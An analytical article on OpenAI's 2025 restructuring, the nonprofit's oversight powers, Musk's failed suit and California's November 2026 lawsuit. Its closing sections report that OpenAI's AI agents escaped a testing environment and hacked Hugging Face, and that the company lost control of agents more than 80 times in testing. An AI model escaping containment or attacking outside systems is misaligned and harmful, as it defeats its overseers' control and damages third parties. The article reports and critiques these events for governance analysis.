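The old structure reserved AGI for the nonprofit, but the new PBC can sell it like any other product. Under the terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft keeps its rights, including rights to AGI, until 2032 and can pursue AGI independently. The coalition called this "a poignant loss", and Wiblin described it as the one area where the attorneys general had not intervened much. The memorandum mentions AGI a few times but does not reserve it for the nonprofit.

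The nonprofit can still stop the PBC from releasing an AGI that it considers unsafe. But it has lost the right to decide who a safe AGI should benefit, for example by keeping it off the market. The SSC's authority also covers only companies that the nonprofit controls, which do not include Microsoft. Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company outside its control.

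Wiblin wasn't sure "how much to cry about this one". If AI spreads through the economy gradually, people will benefit from using the products, and governments can tax the profits. The nonprofit's rights matter more if AGI arrives suddenly and gives its owner enormous power. Whitmer thinks a rapid transformation is likely enough that the loss "stings" for him personally. The coalition accepted that nonprofit control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of selling shares to the public.

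### Good compared with what?

Whitmer has no doubt that the deal is better than the December 2024 proposal. He thinks there is "at least a reasonable argument" that it is also better than the way OpenAI was actually working before then. But compared with what OpenAI was founded to be, he considers it a bad deal and "in some sense a catastrophe".

Comparing the outcome with the December plan makes it look better than it was. Whitmer said the plan may have been an extreme opening offer, meant to make any compromise look like a victory, though he did not claim to know. OpenAI had also dropped part of that plan by May 2025, when it agreed that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The main gains after that were the mission-only rule and the written guarantees for the SSC.

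It is harder to judge the deal against how OpenAI actually operated before. A listener wrote to Wiblin that the nonprofit's control had been "illusory in practice", because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary tech company for years. On this view, people might take the nonprofit's smaller powers more seriously because OpenAI and two attorneys general had deliberately agreed on them. Whitmer replied that this was "not a crazy reaction". A year earlier, it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were watching OpenAI at all. Now the nonprofit's directors must be available to meet them twice a year and the PBC's senior staff every quarter, and the attorneys general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes.

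But the attorneys general could have demanded the same meetings and safety commitments from the LLC without the nonprofit giving up its management of the business. The listener's argument is a good reason to welcome closer supervision, but a weaker reason to reduce what the attorneys general supervise.

Wiblin suggested a better reason for OpenAI's board to give up some control. The board might believe that the company was safer than its rivals and needed to raise money to keep up with them. Whitmer accepted that this could be a fair trade if those premises were true. He had seen little sign that OpenAI was struggling to attract money or talent, but said he lacked the information to be sure. He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had to win the race to fulfil its mission. Speaking only for himself, he said it would have been better to force OpenAI to keep to its original vision, although he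 conceded that this vision was "maybe naive".

When asked why the attorneys general had not demanded more, Whitmer cited politics, since they are elected officials and were negotiating with one of the world's most valuable private companies. He had also seen press reports that California officials took seriously an implied threat by OpenAI to leave the state. The memorandum is consistent with this, since much of its preamble is about jobs and growth in California and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there.

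### Did the campaign make a difference?

Whitmer believes that outside pressure helped by showing the attorneys general that they had public support for taking on a powerful opponent, and by giving their staff context about AI that they might otherwise have lacked. But he doubts that anyone will ever know how much it mattered.

Whitmer mentioned one small sign of the coalition's influence. The coalition had written about the "primacy" of the mission, which is not a standard legal term, and he recalled seeing the word in one of the agreements. It is not in California's memorandum, but Jennings's office used it repeatedly when announcing the deal and said she had focused on primacy since the start of her review. That review began in October 2024, six months before the coalition's first letter. Bonta's office had also started before that letter. In October 2025, the California Attorney General's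 *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half".

The terms of the deal are somewhat better evidence of the coalition's influence. The coalition had asked for a duty to the mission in the PBC's certificate and for a nonprofit with the power to fire directors. The attorneys general obtained a narrower version of the duty and most of the power over directors. They could have arrived at both without the coalition's help, since they had their own lawyers and could demand documents that the coalition never saw. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had changed its plan in discussion with the two states, but that does not show what had persuaded the states. Whitmer's coalition was also one of several groups that lobbied them, and the headline of Bracy's article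 claims credit for getting California to intervene.

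## Who can enforce the deal, and what has happened since?

In November 2025 Whitmer told Wiblin that three parties might still challenge or enforce the deal: the attorneys general, the PBC's shareholders, and Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI. Musk has since lost at trial. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under laws that apply to any business.

### What the attorneys general can do

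Bonta and Jennings can sue OpenAI if it breaks the October 2025 agreements, or sue the nonprofit's directors if they fail in their duty to the mission. A broken agreement should be easier to prove, because a court can check whether OpenAI appointed a director on time but would struggle to judge whether a board had done enough to benefit all of humanity.

The directors' duty is broader than that, however. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit failed to remove PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The committee's reasons would be hard to prove afterwards, so the coalition wanted the attorneys general to make the SSC document them at the time.

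Advocates can only try to persuade the attorneys general to use these powers. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, came out in October 2026, with the agreement still in force. The same coalition probably produced it, since it quotes a letter that its writers sent to Bonta in May.

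### When could shareholders sue?

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Whitmer correctly gave Delaware's threshold as 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $10 billion when the deal closed.

The dollar value of the 2% threshold has risen with OpenAI's valuation. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation of $852 billion, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026), which makes a 2% stake worth about $17 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft both held far more than 2% after the restructuring, but neither is a likely plaintiff. The nonprofit can replace the directors instead of suing, and Microsoft has little reason to complain that OpenAI puts too much weight on profit.

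A listing would make it far easier to sue, because owning $2 million worth of shares would then be enough. A wealthy donor or an advocacy group could afford that stake, which is less than 1/400,000 of the company at the June valuation. They would have to buy early, though, because Delaware generally requires anyone bringing a derivative suit to have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place. OpenAI was still moving toward a listing when the report card came out in October.

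Small shareholders may also have a way around the threshold, which applies to suits over the balancing duty. On safety and security, the PBC's certificate requires directors to consider *only* the mission, so a small shareholder could argue that a suit for breaking that rule isn't about balancing. The argument is untested, and a court might decide that the threshold covers both kinds of suit.

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the mission-only rule would make a suit about safety easier to win, because directors could no longer defend a reckless release by saying they had weighed the risks against the profits. Wiblin doubted that judges could decide what counts as reasonable AI safety, at least until something had gone wrong. Whitmer replied that courts regularly deal with complicated technology in intellectual property cases, and that Delaware's Court of Chancery is unusually good at corporate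 governance. That is a fair answer about judges' competence, but it doesn't address Whitmer's own objection from May that such suits may come too late.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Whitmer and Musk both opposed the restructuring, but Whitmer called Musk "a terrible champion of the people". Musk now has a competing AI business. His lawsuit accused OpenAI of taking donations meant for a charity and using them to build a company for private gain.

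Neither attorney general took Musk's side. Around the time of the December 2024 plan, Jennings filed a brief in the case as a non-party, which Whitmer summarised as "We have our eyes on this". In April 2025 Bonta declined to join the suit. He wrote that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood the offer, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure.

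In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending, but offered Musk an early trial. The restructuring was complete by the time the trial began in spring 2026. Weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

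Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 18 May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the value of the claim at $150 billion. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding about timing before any court could reach that question. The verdict doesn't stop Bonta or Jennings from raising the same question, since neither was a party to the case.

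Whitmer had also predicted that a trial would make the LLC's secret operating agreement public. In May 2025, well before the trial, Obsolete quoted the agreement's most important sentence, under which the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It is not clear whether the trial made the rest public. The full text would still be useful because it could show where the profit caps stood.

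Musk's suit failed, but the trial revealed evidence about the directors' finances that other potential enforcers could use. The report card uses this evidence to allege "a pattern of self-dealing". For example, about two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

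### A safety researcher joins the board

Whitmer's coalition named five signs that would show OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. It wanted directors who would put the mission ahead of the PBC's commercial interests when the two conflicted, a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, proper resources for the SSC, and more openness with the public.

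The clearest good sign is the appointment of Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, while working at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them. Whitmer had feared the appointment of "a shill to Sam Altman", but Christiano is much closer to the person with "really deep expertise and commitment to AI safety and security" that Whitmer had hoped for.

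Christiano also joined the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

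The report card describes the appointment as "the bare minimum" and suggests that it was a public relations move, since it came about six weeks before the deadline and soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. But as Whitmer had pointed out, OpenAI could have met the requirement just by moving an existing director off the PBC's board. It chose a newcomer with relevant expertise instead. The timing may well be evidence of OpenAI's motives, but those motives don't change how much Christiano's vote on the SSC counts.

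The critics have a stronger case about the rest of the board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Once Christiano joined, the nonprofit had 11 directors, and all except Christiano and Kolter were also directors of the PBC. A year earlier, seven of the eight directors had served on both boards. The share of directors with divided loyalties has since fallen slightly, from 88% to 82%, but their number has grown to nine.

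### Have the directors used their power?

Whitmer thought the best evidence of loyalty to the mission would be the nonprofit's board refusing to let the PBC do something profitable that it wanted to do. He acknowledged that the public might never hear about such a refusal. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but it isn't clear whether the SSC had any part in that. If the PBC's own managers chose the pause, it would show that they were being careful but wouldn't show that the nonprofit could overrule them.

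The SSC has said little in public. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes Christiano's appointment as coming amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures. Kolter, who chairs the committee, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's response. OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, only a week earlier, and the committee has the final say on releases. It may have had good reasons to allow this one, but without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed the release carefully.

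The Cerebras contract raises a similar problem. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's four members when the deal closed, and a director who owns part of a supplier has a personal interest in OpenAI's spending. That doesn't prove that D'Angelo or anyone else acted improperly, since they may have stayed out of the vote. Whitmer likewise said in 2025 that some directors may have stepped aside from the restructuring vote without the public knowing.

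Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the nonprofit has hired the people it needs. The coalition wanted the nonprofit to have a chief executive who was independent of the PBC and able to oversee the PBC's safety decisions, which the coalition believed ruled out Altman. Hiring people to give away money would not meet that standard. The coalition also wanted full-time staff and outside experts for the SSC, and Whitmer expected some of these arrangements to stay private.

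The report card suggests that the SSC may lack resources, but its evidence is weak. It cites the coalition's statement of November 2025, which came out just after the restructuring and expressed a worry about the future, so it cannot show what happened in 2026. The critics have better evidence of trouble inside the PBC, where they count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. They say OpenAI closed one of these, the Preparedness team, shortly before the July attack. Losing such teams makes independent staff for the SSC more important, because the committee otherwise depends on the PBC's employees for its information.

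### How open has OpenAI been?

Whitmer wanted OpenAI to publish the terms of the nonprofit's warrant, the September 2024 board resolution that describes the SSC's powers, and a plan for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment. The reported estimate of the warrant's value does not reveal its terms.

The agreements also require the PBC to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law normally requires a PBC to report only every two years, and only to its shareholders. Whitmer promised to go through each report "with a fine-toothed comb" and to tell the attorneys general and the public about any shortcomings. It is unclear whether the first report has been published.

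OpenAI has become more open in other ways. After the July attack it published technical and independent reports and disclosed several other safety incidents. On 16 November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards. They will work on site, under rules about what they examine and when they can publish.

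Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of its models. The group believes this may have broken California's AI safety law, Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

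Outside assessors can probably tell the public more about OpenAI's models than an annual report would. But they don't answer Whitmer's governance question, which is whether the nonprofit's directors are using the powers that the attorneys general preserved for them. The SSC could answer much of it by publishing the reasons for its decisions, with sensitive details removed.

### California sues

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC. The case centres on a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta had already opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena.

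In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the board of the nonprofit that Bonta is suing.

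The complaint's caption cites two California laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, broadly something that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

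Neither law depends on OpenAI's origins as a charity. The caption cites no charity law, and the complaint's introduction does not mention the October 2025 agreement. Suing the nonprofit does not make this a charity case either. The Florida Attorney General's Office also named the nonprofit as a defendant in a suit under consumer protection and common law.

Bonta could have made the agreement central to the case, since it puts the SSC in charge of overseeing safety during model development and the complaint is largely about poor safety during development. But a suit against the nonprofit's directors would have to show that they had failed in their duties, whereas the laws Bonta chose let him focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public. A charity case would also invite questions about an arrangement that Bonta had accepted a year earlier. He could still bring a charity case later,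 and evidence from the current suit might help him.

The suit also casts doubt on how much the agreement improved oversight. Whitmer had welcomed the regular meetings it guaranteed between OpenAI and the attorneys general, but Bonta now accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he says the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the meetings did not give Bonta the information he needed about the most serious safety failure since the deal.

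OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, had strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

Other states have also pressured OpenAI without relying on the restructuring agreements. At least eight had already sued over harm that they say ChatGPT caused its users. In June 2026, a group of 42 attorneys general began investigating how OpenAI treats users, including children, and handles their data. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.
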